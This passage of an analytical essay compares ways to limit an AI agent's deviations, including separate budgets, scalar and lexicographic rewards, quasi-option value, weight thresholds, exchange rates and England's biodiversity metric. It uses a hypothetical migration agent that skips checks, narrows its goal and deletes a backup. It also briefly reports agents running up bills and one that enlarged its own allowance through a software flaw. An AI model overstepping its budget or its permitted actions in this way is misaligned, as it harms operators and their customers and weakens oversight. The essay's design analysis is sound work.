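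The risk limit applies to each change separately, so it doesn't cap the total risk across changes. With ε at 1%, fifty independent changes could each pass while the probability of at least one violation reached 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. For fully automatic agents, the survey also lists a limit on how often they act, which would reduce this problem. Bilal and colleagues present the scheme as a template and say operators must calibrate ε for each deployment. None of the studies they reviewed tested the full procedure.

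Software with several resource limits already exists. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, describe a case from late 2025 in which two agents with no budget or stop condition kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. Ye and Tan's software can limit tokens, calls to outside services, rounds of work, web searches, computing time and dollars, and it ends the job when any one limit is reached. They also compared eight widely used toolkits for building agents. All eight could limit rounds and running time, and seven fully supported token limits, but none had a built-in budget for money.

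*Concordat* (2026), a software library for agents, limits tokens, tool calls and dollars, and stops a run when any of them runs out. It also shortens the model's next response to fit the remaining tokens. When an agent delegates work, its helper's allowance comes out of its own, so the two can't spend the same dollar twice. An earlier version ignored an exhausted dollar budget and let an agent enlarge its own allowance by giving a helper a negative one. Developers fixed both faults, but a system with several limits has several places for such mistakes. *Token Budgets* (2026), a catalogue of 63 cases in which agents overran their budgets, reports another such mistake. When the researchers tried to test Ye and Tan's software, it failed to run in all 90 trials because a new version had renamed its limits.

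*CLAUSE* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2025) presents a question-answering system whose agents assemble evidence from a database of linked facts. The operator can set separate limits on edits, steps and tokens, and the agents stop when they reach any limit. Alternatively, the operator can set a penalty for using each resource, and the agents then make an edit only if its estimated usefulness exceeds its penalty. The researchers trained the system with a separate multiplier for each limit, because a single penalty would make it hard to control use of the three resources independently.

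Nearly all these limits apply to resources a meter can count. The exception is the risk limit for network changes, which depends on an estimate. These systems therefore show that separate budgets work for money and tokens, but provide little evidence on whether such budgets work for changed goals or irreversible effects.

### The dispute over scalar reward

Researchers in reinforcement learning have a related dispute about whether a single number can represent everything an agent should care about. *Reward is Enough* (David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, 2021) argues that maximising one reward is enough to produce intelligence. It says that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and that a general method for maximising it would also cover special cases such as multiple objectives.

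Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that a weighted sum can miss the best compromise. Suppose the migration agent could move 60,000 customers with no skipped checks, 65,000 with one or 80,000 with two. A weighted sum ranks one skipped check above none only if it deducts less than 5,000 customers per skipped check, and above two only if it deducts more than 15,000. No deduction meets both conditions, but a limit of one skipped check makes that option the best choice. They add that no scalar can represent a lexical ranking. They also argue that an agent that tracks its objectives separately can adapt at once when priorities change, and can explain which objective it sacrificed. In their view, a single score makes unsafe behaviour more likely, because if the designer leaves something out of it, no second objective restrains the agent.

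The example with one skipped check is a good argument against prices alone, but a weaker one against a scalar budget, because a limit of $120 at $120 per check would also stop the agent after one skipped check. An operator can get some of the other benefits of separate budgets by itemising the charges behind the total.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives defenders of scalar reward a more precise reply by proving that a single reward can represent a set of preferences exactly when the preferences satisfy five conditions. One of these, *independence*, requires that if you prefer *A* to *B*, you also prefer a gamble between *A* and some third outcome to the same gamble with *B* in place of *A*. The paper also shows that preferences that limit expected totals can violate independence.

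The same thing can happen in the migration. Suppose the limit is an average of half a skipped check. The operator then prefers the standard method, because skipping a check breaks the limit. But if a coin toss decides whether the company cancels the job before it starts, a plan to skip one check averages half a skipped check, which is within the limit. That plan moves 40,000 customers on average, compared with 30,000 for the standard method, so the operator now prefers it, even though the coin toss has nothing to do with whether checks matter.

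This is a serious objection to limits on averages. A hard cap on every run avoids the reversal, since the agent would still break it whenever the job went ahead. Bowling and colleagues also assume *completeness*, meaning that any two outcomes can be compared. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting scalar reward therefore excludes goals whose values can't be compared or measured on one scale. Someone who thinks that a lost backup and a narrowed goal have no common measure will reject completeness, so the proof can't settle the disagreement.

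In *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert favour multiple objectives for AI safety but write that "setting some kind of relative scale between objectives is unavoidable". Their agent needs this scale to choose between actions that serve different objectives. A supervisor that only decides when to stop a run doesn't need one, so separate limits are easier to defend for budgets than for rewards.

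### The costs of separate limits

An agent often stops with much of its allowance unused (*stranded headroom*). In the migration, when the agent exceeds the 2-point limit on steps, the other three budgets still have 16 of their 18 points, or $640 at $40 a point. Stopping the agent protects nothing if the check it skipped was a formality.

Extra limits also cause more halts. Suppose a harmless run has a 5% chance of exceeding any given limit. If those chances are independent, four limits stop 19% of harmless runs and ten limits stop 40%. To bring the overall rate back to 5% with four limits, the operator would have to loosen each one until only 1.3% of harmless runs exceeded it.

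The opposite failure occurs when a run stays just within every limit but the total loss is unacceptable. If four managers each allow $400 of expected loss in their own area, a run can reach an expected loss of $1,600 without exceeding any limit, even if the company would accept only $800 in total. Ye and Tan suggest monitoring the resource closest to its limit, which is useful for predicting when a job will stop. But the reading is 90% whether an agent has used 90% of one allowance and little of the others, or 90% of all of them. The operator could add an overall limit to distinguish these cases, but would then need a common unit.

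Some deviations also fit more than one category, and the choice of category can decide whether they pass. The narrowed goal uses 4 points, which is within the limit of 5 for a change of goal. But the agent also failed to copy 40,000 customers' records, which the approved plan required. If the operator classes this as a skipped step, the same 4 points exceed the limit of 2. Deducting the points from both budgets would count the same customers twice. Under a scalar budget, the category doesn't affect the total as long as the number of points stays the same, so an agent can't gain by relabelling what it did.

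Other deviations fit no category. In *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026), agents have separate limits on tool calls and tokens, but a failed call doesn't count as a tool call, so an agent that keeps retrying a broken tool uses up only tokens. The risk limit proposed by Bilal and colleagues applies only to changes, so an agent that reads private customer data and repeats it in a report doesn't use up any of that limit. They cover that case with separate redaction rules, which the operator must think of in advance.

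## Lexical priority for irreversible effects

Under separate budgets, the migration agent may still delete one backup, because the limit for irreversible effects allows one. Supporters of lexical priority object to this because they think an agent should never permanently destroy something to save money, time or effort.

### Why an irreversible loss might come first

The best argument for this view is that every charge in a budget is an estimate and may be wrong. If the company charges $120 for a skipped check and later finds that the right figure is $240, it can raise the charge, run the missing checks and repair the faulty exports. If it charges $400 for deleting the backup and then learns that the backup held the only copy of records it must produce in court, it can raise the charge for next time, but it can't recover the records. So the operator shouldn't let savings on other steps offset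 a loss it can't repair if the charge turns out to be too low.

The argument is most convincing for things that are unique or poorly understood. A company that has deleted a thousand old backups, by contrast, has a fairly good idea of how much harm a deletion does, even though none of the deletions can be undone.

### Quasi-option value

Economists have calculated what the chance to learn is worth. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied activities with uncertain environmental costs, and their idea became known as *quasi-option value*: the value of the information someone gains by delaying an irreversible decision. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model for a tract of land that an owner can preserve or develop in either of two periods. Development is permanent,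 and by the start of the second period the owner knows what each use is worth. Applied to the backup, the formula is

quasi-option value = E[max(keep, delete)] − max(E[keep], E[delete])

where E is the expected value, and "keep" and "delete" are what each choice will be worth in the second period. The first term describes an owner who learns the facts and then chooses. The second describes one who has to choose on averages.

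Suppose the company will find out next month whether it needs the old backup. The backup has a 2% chance of being needed, in which case it is worth $20,000, and otherwise it is worth nothing. Deleting it frees storage worth $50 this month and $450 after that.

| Choice this month | Value if the company ignores what it learns | Value if it uses what it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the backup | $50 + $450 = $500 | $500 |
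| Keep it for now | the larger of $400 and $450 = $450 | 2% × $20,000 + 98% × $450 = $841 |

The company should delete the backup now if it considers only average outcomes, but it should wait if it accounts for what it could learn in the meantime. The quasi-option value is $841 − $450 = $391. This value can never be negative, because someone who waits can ignore the new information.

The premium is also finite. If the storage were worth $400 this month instead of $50, deleting the backup now would be worth $850, and the company should go ahead. Arrow and Fisher conclude that good policy will generally involve "some restriction of the activity", which is much weaker than a ban. A scalar budget could include this premium by charging an extra $391 for deleting the backup before next month.

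The premium also depends on the chance to learn. Fisher explains that postponing a decision has no value unless the decision maker expects to learn something by waiting, and the OECD lists the opportunity to learn as a condition, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whatever the owner decided. If the company could discover the backup's value only by deleting it and seeing who complained, it would learn nothing by waiting.

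The 2% and $20,000 estimates may be wrong, as a supporter of lexical priority could point out. That is a good reason for a higher charge, but it justifies absolute priority only if the operator believes that no sum could make up for the loss. Few people would say this of an old backup, though conservationists do say it of some irreplaceable habitats.

### The order as a pair of numbers

Written as a pair of irreversible effects and other charges, the migration run is (1, $360), for one deleted backup and $80 + $120 + $160 for the other deviations. From best to worst, an operator would rank it among some alternatives like this:

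(0, $9,000), (1, $360), (1, $500), (2, $0)

The dollars matter only between the two plans that each delete one backup.

It would be convenient to replace each pair with a single score that gives the same ranking. In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu used this ordering as an example of one that no such score can represent, as Suppes (1955), in *Decision Processes*, notes in a review of the book in which the result appeared. The result applies when the first number can take any value on a continuous scale, such as gigabytes of lost data. Dean, in *Utility Maximization 2*, gives a short proof, which works as follows for the migration:

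1. Suppose a score exists, with higher scores for worse plans. For any amount of lost data, take two plans that both lose that amount, one costing $1 and the other $2. The second must score higher, so there is a gap between their scores.
2. A plan that loses more data must score higher than both, whatever it costs. The gaps for different amounts of data therefore never overlap.
3. Every gap contains at least one fraction. Since the gaps don't overlap, each amount of data has a fraction that no other amount shares.
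4. All the fractions can go into one endless list, but the amounts between 0 and 1 gigabyte can't, because there are too many of them. There aren't enough fractions to go round, so the score can't exist.

Any ledger that reduces each plan to one ordinary number will therefore rank some plans wrongly. But the theorem matters less in practice than it may seem. Zheng, in *A Note on Utility Representations of Lexicographic Preferences*, proves that a single score does exist when every quantity except the last in the ranking can go into a list. Deleted backups come in whole numbers, and so do bytes. Zheng's example of such a score is

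score = x + arctan(y)/π

Here *x* can be the number of deleted backups and *y* the other charges in thousands of dollars. The second term maps any sum of money to a value from 0 to 0.5. The migration run scores 1.11, while a run that deletes no backups and overspends by a million dollars scores just under 0.5.

This score ranks finished plans correctly, but it fails as a running total. An overspend of $1,000 scores 0.25, so four such overspends add up to 1, the same as a deleted backup. A single overspend of $4,000 scores only 0.42.

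With ordinary numbers, any positive charge, repeated often enough, will exceed any other charge. Rizza (2015), in *Nonstandard utilities for lexicographically decomposable orderings*, observes that the lexicographic order lacks this property, because no multiple of the lesser quantity exceeds one unit of the greater. He restores addition by writing the score as r + εs, where r is the greater quantity, s is the lesser, and ε is an *infinitesimal*, a positive number smaller than every ordinary positive fraction. A bookkeeper could get the same effect by keeping running totals in two columns, one for lost data and one for dollars, and comparing dollars only when lost data is tied.

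### Algorithms that follow a ranking

In an early design for limiting side effects, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020) rank the agent's assigned task first and avoiding side effects second. Their paper, *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models*, uses a *lexicographic Markov decision process*, which replaces the single reward of an ordinary decision process with a ranked list of rewards. Under a strict ranking, the agent would avoid a side effect only if doing so did not reduce its task performance. The researchers therefore allow some *slack*, the amount of task performance that the agent may give up to cause fewer side effects.

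They also describe how to find the smallest slack that avoids side effects altogether. The software finds the best plan for the task, disables every action that causes a side effect, and finds the best plan again. The slack is the difference in performance between the two plans. If no plan remains, the software reports an infinite slack, and a user has to decide how much to tolerate.

The researchers tested the design on a 15-by-15 grid with puddles. Each move costs 1 at high speed and 2 at low speed. Driving fast through a puddle splashes water and adds a penalty of 5, or 10 if a pedestrian is near. If the shortest route crosses three puddles, a slack of 3 lets the agent slow down for all of them. The agent knew nothing about splashing at first, but learning from feedback, such as a person approving or rejecting its actions, significantly reduced the splashing. However, the design ranks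 the task first, so a migration agent with a slack of $30 would delete the backup if keeping it cost $31.

Skalse and colleagues developed general methods in 2022 that accept any ranked list of rewards, so a designer can put safety first. In one family of methods, the agent chooses an action in these steps:

1. For each action, it estimates the future total of every reward.
2. It keeps the actions whose estimate for the first reward is within a tolerance τ of the best.
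3. Among those, it keeps the actions within τ of the best for the second reward, and so on down the list.
4. It picks at random from whatever is left.

Making the first reward −1 for every irreversible effect comes close to lexical priority. Skalse and colleagues prove that the agent's behaviour converges to the best one under the ranking, provided that τ is smaller than the smallest difference between any two actions and that the agent tries every action in every situation infinitely often. In general, nobody can know in advance whether the first condition holds. The second is impossible for irreversible effects outside a simulation, because an agent can't repeatedly delete the only backup. Skalse and colleagues say their methods don't guarantee safety during learning.

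Their experiments compared three lexicographic agents with three algorithms for constrained learning, in simulations with ten runs each. When the task was to balance a pole on a cart without leaving a safe zone, one lexicographic agent earned the most reward of all the safe agents, while the other two were more cautious and earned less. On a grid with unsafe squares, the safest agent was a lexicographic one that never earned any reward, but the other two lexicographic agents earned the most.

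The third test was driving through a busy intersection, with collisions ranked first and reaching the destination second. Every algorithm collided about as often as an agent acting at random, but still got better at reaching the destination. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, though a designer who ranked collisions first might disagree. When an agent can't find a way to reduce collisions, its options look about equally safe to it, so it chooses between them by the second goal, whereas a veto would have kept the car parked.

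#### Guarantees and recorded data

Later work addressed the losses during learning. Xue, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards*, present the first algorithm for learning with several objectives that has a proven limit on *regret*, the total shortfall from the best possible behaviour over all attempts. For the objective in place *i* of the ranking, and ignoring logarithmic factors, regret grows no faster than

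(1 + λ + … + λⁱ⁻¹) × √(d²H⁴K)

where *K* is the number of attempts, *H* the number of steps in each, *d* the number of features that describe a situation, and λ a measure of how strongly the objectives conflict. With λ = 2, the first factor is 1 for the top objective, 3 for the second and 7 for the third, so the guarantee is tightest where it matters most.

Because the limit grows with the square root of the number of attempts, four times as many attempts only double it, and the average shortfall per attempt falls towards zero. But the limit on the total keeps growing. If the top objective is to preserve backups, the guarantee allows the agent to destroy more and more of them as it learns, though at a falling rate. That is acceptable for delivery delays but not for the loss of the only copy of something.

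*LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids trial and error by training the agent only on recorded data. The agent first learns to minimise safety costs and then to maximise reward, staying close to the recorded behaviour in both stages. On a standard set of robotics and driving tests, it had fewer safety violations and performed better than agents trained with ordinary constraints. This approach suits irreversible effects much better than trial and error, as long as the records contain enough examples of the harm for the agent to recognise it.

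### Slack is a small budget

Designers allow slack because exact ties are rare. If one migration method loses 5.000 gigabytes and another loses 5.001, strict priority selects the first even if it costs $50,000 more. With enough slack, the two methods tie and the rule selects the cheaper one.

That makes slack a budget for the top objective. Skalse and colleagues prove that with a tolerance of τ at each step, the agent can end up short of the best result on the first reward by as much as

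τ/(1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.01, the limit is 1. If the first reward is −1 for each deleted backup, a tolerance of one hundredth of a backup per step can cost the equivalent of a whole backup over the run.

In LexiSafe, Yang and colleagues call safety a "non-negotiable priority", but they accept any behaviour whose expected safety cost is at most κ, which they call the safety budget. In the second stage of training, the agent may let its safety cost rise to κ in return for any gain in reward. This stage solves the same constrained decision process that underlies separate budgets.

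A budget of this kind still needs no exchange rate, because it is in the units of the top objective. But the agent may use all of it for a tiny gain on a lower objective. With a slack of 1 gigabyte, the agent would lose a gigabyte of data if that saved one cent.

Slack also differs from an ordinary budget in its starting point. A budget counts from zero, but Skalse and colleagues measure slack from the best option available. Suppose the slack is 1 gigabyte and the agent has three methods:

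| Method | Data lost for good | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0 GB | $300 |
| Normal | 0.8 GB | $200 |
| Fast | 1.6 GB | $100 |

The careful method loses the least data, but the normal method is within 1 gigabyte of it and faster, so the agent chooses the normal one. If the careful method becomes unavailable, the normal method becomes the best, and the agent switches to the fast method, which is within 1 gigabyte of the normal one. The agent then loses twice as much data because a method it hadn't chosen is no longer available. Under a fixed budget of 1 gigabyte, it would choose the normal method both times. Unlike the fixed budget, however, the ranking still gives an answer when every method exceeds the budget.

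Qiu, Wang and colleagues object in *LPPG-RL* that earlier methods need thresholds tuned to the scale of each reward. Their software adjusts the agent's behaviour only in directions that, to a first approximation, make no higher-ranked objective worse. They set the slack to zero by default but allow more where a strict ranking is impractical.

### Imitating priority with a large weight

An operator who wants to keep a single total could give irreversible effects a very high charge and hope that it works like priority. Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, do this in Risk-Aware Causal Gating, software that decides which tools an AI agent can see at each step. It looks for the plan with the lowest score:

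score = number of steps + λ × total risk

A step's risk is 0 if it only reads information, 1 if it makes a reversible change, and 4 if it is irreversible, is visible to outsiders or transfers something of value. Iyer and Suresh Babu describe 4 as the smallest whole number that makes one high-risk step outweigh two moderate ones, although 3 would also meet that condition.

The priority for irreversible steps fails when there are enough moderate ones. Five moderate steps have a total risk of 5, while one irreversible step has a risk of 4. The full score also counts the steps themselves, so the order reverses with even fewer. At the default λ of 2, an irreversible step scores 1 + 2 × 4 = 9 and a moderate one scores 1 + 2 × 1 = 3, so three moderate steps tie with one irreversible step and four score higher. Raising λ doesn't help, because four moderate steps score 4 + 4λ, which is always 3 more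 than 1 + 4λ. If an agent could reach its goal either by deleting a file or by making four reversible changes, the software would select the deletion.

Iyer and Suresh Babu claim only that the weights protect against short chains of steps. Their software relies instead on a veto for safety, which hides any risky tool until a trusted source, such as the user, has authorised it. In their tests, no unauthorised tool became visible at any value of the weight λ. The weight affected only the share of tasks the agent completed, which was 89% at λ = 0.5 and 100% at λ = 2.

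#### How large the weight must be

Let *m* be the largest charge that an ordinary step can have, and *W* the charge for an irreversible one. The hardest case compares a plan whose only charge is *W* with a reversible plan of *n* steps that each cost *m*. For the reversible plan to rank higher,

W > n × m

If an ordinary step in the migration can use up to 4 points, a 12-step plan needs a weight above 48, almost five times the 10 points that the operator assigned to the backup. A 100-step plan needs a weight above 400. No fixed weight *W* works for plans of every length, because ordinary steps that use up to *m* points each can total *W* or more in any plan with at least *W*/*m* steps.

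If irreversible losses also vary in size, the weight per unit must exceed *n* × *m*/*s*, where *s* is the smallest difference between them. As *s* approaches zero, the required weight grows without limit, which is the continuous case that Debreu's theorem rules out.

A fixed weight can work if the operator limits both the number of steps and the charge per step, but it is still awkward for training an agent. Qiu and colleagues note that developers have to set extreme weights by hand and search among the results, with no guarantee that the agent will respect the higher priorities.

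Lexical priority is easier to achieve with a budget than with a ranking. If the limit is 20 points and every irreversible effect adds 21, any run that causes one exceeds the limit, however long the plan is, because no other charge can be negative. The charge therefore works as a veto, as does TurnTrout's penalty of 1.01 for enlarging the impact budget.

### Which effects count as irreversible

Lexical priority also needs a limit on which effects come first, because almost everything an agent does leaves some permanent trace. Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time is linear. The migration agent can't unsend the welcome message or recover the electricity it has used. A veto on all such effects would forbid the approved plan, and a strict ranking might choose between plans by how much electricity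 they use.

One reply is to set a threshold for the time and cost of undoing an effect, as Chen's insurance contract does. Suppose the limits are one week and $1,000. A deletion that costs $999 to reverse is then an ordinary deviation, while one that costs $1,001 takes priority over everything else in the plan. A small change in the hosting provider's prices could move an action across the threshold. Like any cap on single actions, the threshold would also treat ten deletions that each cost $500 to reverse as ordinary deviations.

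Another reply is to list the agent's tools by risk. Iyer and Suresh Babu had two people independently sort the tools into the three levels of risk and used the higher level wherever they disagreed, for instance over a calendar update that might move a legal deadline. Anyone can inspect such a list and dispute an entry. However, their list groups sending an email with deleting a file, so the welcome message counts as much as the lost backup, as it did under relative reachability.

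The labels are also assigned to tools regardless of the situation, and Iyer and Suresh Babu acknowledge that a harmless step can become dangerous in combination with others. Deleting a backup is routine when three other copies exist. An entry such as "deleting the last copy of customer data" would be more precise, but the software would then have to track how many copies there are.

The remaining option is to treat irreversibility as a matter of degree. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* proposes two considerations: how far an effect would fade by itself, and how far people could reverse it if they tried. Customers soon forget a welcome message, but a lost backup doesn't come back with time. A graded measure avoids the sudden jump at a threshold but fits badly with lexical priority. If the grade is still compared first, a difference of one cent in undo cost outweighs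 any other consideration. If the operator instead adds the undo cost to the other charges, irreversible effects can again be traded off against other effects.

A short list is therefore the easiest of the three to combine with a strict rule. The operator can veto a few specific effects and charge everything else to the budget according to how hard it is to undo. This keeps the veto from blocking ordinary work, but someone still has to decide what goes on the list, and every entry implies that no saving could justify that loss. The list also has to specify whether it covers effects that are possible but not certain.

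## Can exchange rates between unlike deviations be justified?

An operator who vetoes a few irreversible effects still needs exchange rates to count everything else against a single budget. In the database migration, a skipped check counts as $120 and a lost backup as $400, but those figures rest on invented estimates. Economists and decision analysts have worked out when such rates can exist and how to ask people for them. Since 2024, England has used official rates to decide whether builders have made up for the habitats they destroy.

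### When charges can be added

A sum counts each deviation as a fixed amount, whatever else has gone wrong. This works only if the operator's preferences show *mutual preferential independence*, meaning that the rate at which the operator would trade some deviations against each other doesn't depend on how bad the remaining ones are. If the operator would spend up to $120 to avoid a skipped check, that figure must be the same whether or not the backup still exists.

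Debreu proved in *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory* (1960) that, with three or more kinds of deviation, this property lets a sum of charges represent the operator's ranking of outcomes, provided the ranking is complete and consistent and does not jump when an outcome changes very slightly. Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky reached a similar result in *Foundations of Measurement* (1971) from different assumptions. One of those assumptions is that enough small deviations outweigh any large one, which rules out lexical priority. If the conditions hold and "no deviation" counts as zero, the charges are fixed except for a common multiplier. They are then on a ratio scale, as a running total requires.

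Keeney and Raiffa, in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), explain how to test for independence by interviewing the decision maker. Four kinds of deviation form six pairs, but checking the three pairs that include spending is enough. For each pair, the analyst asks whether the trade-off would change if the other two deviations were worse.

The migration can fail this test. Suppose a faulty export costs $4,000 to repair while the old backup exists and $20,000 once it is gone. With a 3% chance of a fault, skipping a check has an expected loss of $120 with the backup and $600 without it. The operator would therefore prefer an agent that skips the check to one that overspends by $300 if the backup exists, but would prefer the overspend if it is gone. In a sum, both agents receive the same charge for the lost backup, so that charge doesn't affect their ranking. To match both preferences,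 the charge for skipping the check would have to be both lower and higher than the charge for overspending by $300, which is impossible.

The usual remedy is to charge for the outcome that matters instead of the steps that lead to it. The check and the backup both protect customer records, so the operator could merge them into one item and charge $120 if only the check is skipped, $400 if only the backup is lost and $1,000 if both happen. The merged item then only has to be independent of the other items.

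A budget of expected losses must meet a stricter condition, because it also counts deviations that may not happen. In one gamble, the agent skips the check and deletes the backup if a coin lands heads, and does neither if it lands tails. In a second gamble, it skips only the check on heads and deletes only the backup on tails. At 3 points for skipping the check and 10 for deleting the backup, both gambles average 6.5 points. An operator who particularly fears losing both protections at once would prefer the second gamble, but a budget that adds separate points for each deviation can't represent that preference.

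### Asking people for their rates

In the direct method, the analyst asks the operator to compare a run that skips one check with a run that overspends by $50, then by $100, and so on until the two seem equally bad. If the operator's answers are $120 for skipping a check and $400 for losing the backup, losing the backup should seem worse than skipping three checks and better than skipping four. An operator who says that losing the backup is as bad as skipping ten checks has given inconsistent answers and needs to reconsider them.

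*Swing weighting* covers all the deviations at once. The operator imagines a run in which every deviation is at its worst plausible level, picks the deviation they would most like to bring back to zero, and rates that improvement at 100. They then rate the other improvements relative to it.

| Deviation | Worst level | Rating | Rating per unit | Equivalent in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra spending | $800 | 100 | 0.125 per dollar | $1 |
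| Skipped checks | 4 | 60 | 15 per check | $120 |
| Lost backup | 1 | 50 | 50 per backup | $400 |
| Customers left behind | 50,000 | 25 | 0.0005 per customer | $0.004 |

These invented ratings give the same charges as before, including $160 for the 40,000 customers. The ratings mean nothing without the second column. Suppose the operator had said only that the backup is "half as important as spending". If the analyst assumes that extra spending ranges up to $200, the backup is worth $100. If the analyst assumes a range of up to $8,000, it is worth $4,000. At $40 a point, that raises the charge for the backup from 2.5 points to 100.

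Stating importance without a range is a common mistake. A manager who says that safety matters more than cost, or who gives safety a weight of 70%, hasn't provided an exchange rate. Naming the range doesn't fully fix the problem. Von Nitzsch and Weber found in experiments published in 1993 that people adjust their weights too little when the range changes. Trade-off questions are safer because they always compare definite amounts.

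### How much the verdict depends on the rates

The migration's total is 19 points, one below the limit, with the deletion counted as 10. The run fails if the deletion counts as more than 11 points, which is an expected loss of $440. The operator estimated a 2% chance that someone would need the backup, and any chance above 2.2% would fail the run. Among 1,000 old backups, a rate of 2.3% means that people need 23 instead of 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even a company with excellent records therefore couldn't defend this verdict.

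The largest charge deserves the most scrutiny. A 20% error in the charge for the deletion changes the total by 2 points, while the same error in the charge for overspending changes it by 0.4. Small errors in the same direction can also change the result. If every charge is 6% too low, the true total is 20.2 and the run should have failed.

An operator can allow for this by giving each rate a range. Suppose every true charge lies somewhere between half and twice the estimate. At any rates in that range, a run with a total of 10 points or less is within the 20-point limit, and a run with more than 40 is over it. Between 10 and 40, the verdict depends on the true charges, which nobody can settle, so the software should refer the run to a person. The migration falls in this band. Narrowing the band requires better evidence about the charges, not more decimal places.

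### Values with no common measure

Some philosophers think that better estimates wouldn't solve the problem. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), calls two options *incommensurable* if neither is better and they aren't equally good. A small change to one option can reveal this. Suppose the operator can't say whether losing the backup is worse than overspending by $400. If the two were equally bad, overspending by $410 would be worse than losing the backup. But the operator is just as undecided about $410, so the two weren't equally bad at $400.

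Raz also argues that valuing something can include refusing to put a price on it. Someone who would give up a friend's companionship for enough money doesn't understand friendship. It is hard to think of a database check this way, though a promise to customers about their private data comes closer.

*The Possibility of Parity* (Chang, 2002) makes the milder claim that two things can lack a common unit and still be comparable, because they may be "on a par", which Chang treats as a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Extreme cases suggest that some comparison is possible. Losing the only copy of the customer database is clearly worse than overspending by a dollar, even though these losses are as different in kind as the backup and the $400.

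Economists usually reply that every choice reveals a rate. A company that allows the deletion to save $500, but not to save $300, acts as if the backup were worth between $300 and $500. The multipliers in the section on separate budgets show that even limits in different units imply a rate. On this view, people who refuse to name a rate still use one that nobody can examine.

The reply is right that choices imply exchange rates, but it doesn't show that those rates are correct or even that there is only one. Suppose one team spends $600 to avoid skipping a check while another skips a check to save $50. No single rate fits both choices. This inconsistency is the best argument for having a common rate, because if the two teams swapped decisions, the company would skip the same number of checks and save $550. Any common rate between $50 and $600 would lead the teams to make the swapped decisions,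 so the company can benefit from consistency without knowing the true value of a check.

Raz's argument therefore weakens the case for exact rates but not for ranges. If a lost backup is clearly worse than a $50 overspend and clearly better than a $5,000 one, the operator can still judge any run whose verdict is the same whether the backup is valued at $50 or $5,000. Only runs whose verdict differs between those two values need a decision that no formula can justify.

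### Habitat trading in England

Most new developments in England must increase the value of habitats by at least 10%, measured in *biodiversity units*. The requirement began in February 2024, and the government's guidance page *Calculate biodiversity value with the statutory biodiversity metric* (last updated June 2026) gives 2 November 2026 as the starting date for major infrastructure projects. The environment department, Defra, explains the rules in *The Statutory Biodiversity Metric User Guide* (2024, last updated June 2026). The rules combine a common unit, separate accounts and special treatment for habitats that can't be replaced.

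For an existing habitat, the formula is

units = area × distinctiveness × condition × strategic significance

For a new habitat, ecologists multiply the result by further factors for difficulty, delay and, if the habitat is outside the development site, distance. The values come from Defra's *Statutory biodiversity metric (including small sites)* (2023), which the government presented to Parliament.

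| Factor | Meaning | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness | How rare and rich in species the type of habitat is | 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 |
| Condition | Quality of this particular patch | 1 (poor) to 3 (good) |
| Strategic significance | Whether it fits the local plan for nature | 1 to 1.15 |
| Difficulty | Risk that creating the habitat fails | 1 (low) to 0.1 (very high) |
| Delay | Years until it reaches the promised condition | 1, falling 3.5% a year to 0.32 |
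| Distance | Where the new habitat is | 1, 0.75 or 0.5 |

These factors have different justifications. The 3.5% is the Treasury's recommended discount rate for public spending in general. The difficulty factor is an estimate that experience could confirm or refute. The distance factor is partly an incentive to provide habitat on or near the site, as Defra's *The statutory biodiversity metric* (2024) explains. This incentive may reduce the benefit to conservation, since a study reported in Keating's *Biodiversity Net Gain* found that the rules could be twice as effective for conservation if developers didn't have to invest near their projects.

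The distinctiveness scores are the least justified. Defra sorts habitats into bands and numbers them in equal steps, so one hectare in the top band counts as much as four in the low band. Ranking the habitats doesn't justify those ratios. Defra describes the units as a proxy, to be treated as relative values.

#### One site

Suppose a developer buys two hectares of modified grassland, such as ordinary farm pasture, in moderate condition. Its distinctiveness and condition each score 2, so the site has 2 × 2 × 2 × 1 = 8 units, and the developer must end up with 8.8. The builders clear everything and cover one hectare with houses and roads, which score zero. They sow the other with a new habitat, and the choice of habitat determines whether the developer reaches 8.8 units.

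| New habitat on one hectare | Calculation | Units | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral grassland, moderate condition in 5 years | 4 × 2 × 0.837 | 6.70 | −16% |
| Neutral grassland, good condition in 10 years | 4 × 3 × 0.700 | 8.40 | +5% |
| The same, where the local plan calls for it | 4 × 3 × 0.700 × 1.15 | 9.66 | +21% |
| Lowland meadow, good condition in 15 years | 8 × 3 × 0.33 × 0.586 | 4.64 | −42% |

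Only the third option passes. It differs from the first in the forecast condition of the grass in ten years and in a bonus for location. The lowland meadow is in the top band for distinctiveness, but it receives little more than half as many units as good neutral grassland because it is harder and slower to create. The lower score is sensible if the difficulty factor is right. If the true chance of success is well above a third, the formula gives developers an unjustified incentive to avoid creating a rare habitat.

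Because the formula multiplies its factors, the effect of changing one depends on the others, unlike in a simple sum. Improving a hectare from poor to moderate condition adds 2 units on modified grassland and 8 on a lowland meadow, before the deductions for risk and delay. But a site's total is the sum of its patches' scores, as if the patches had no effect on one another. Ten scattered hectares score the same as one block of ten, although many species need large areas. Defra asks developers to make patches big enough to function ecologically, but the formula doesn't enforce this.

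#### Three accounts with limited exchange

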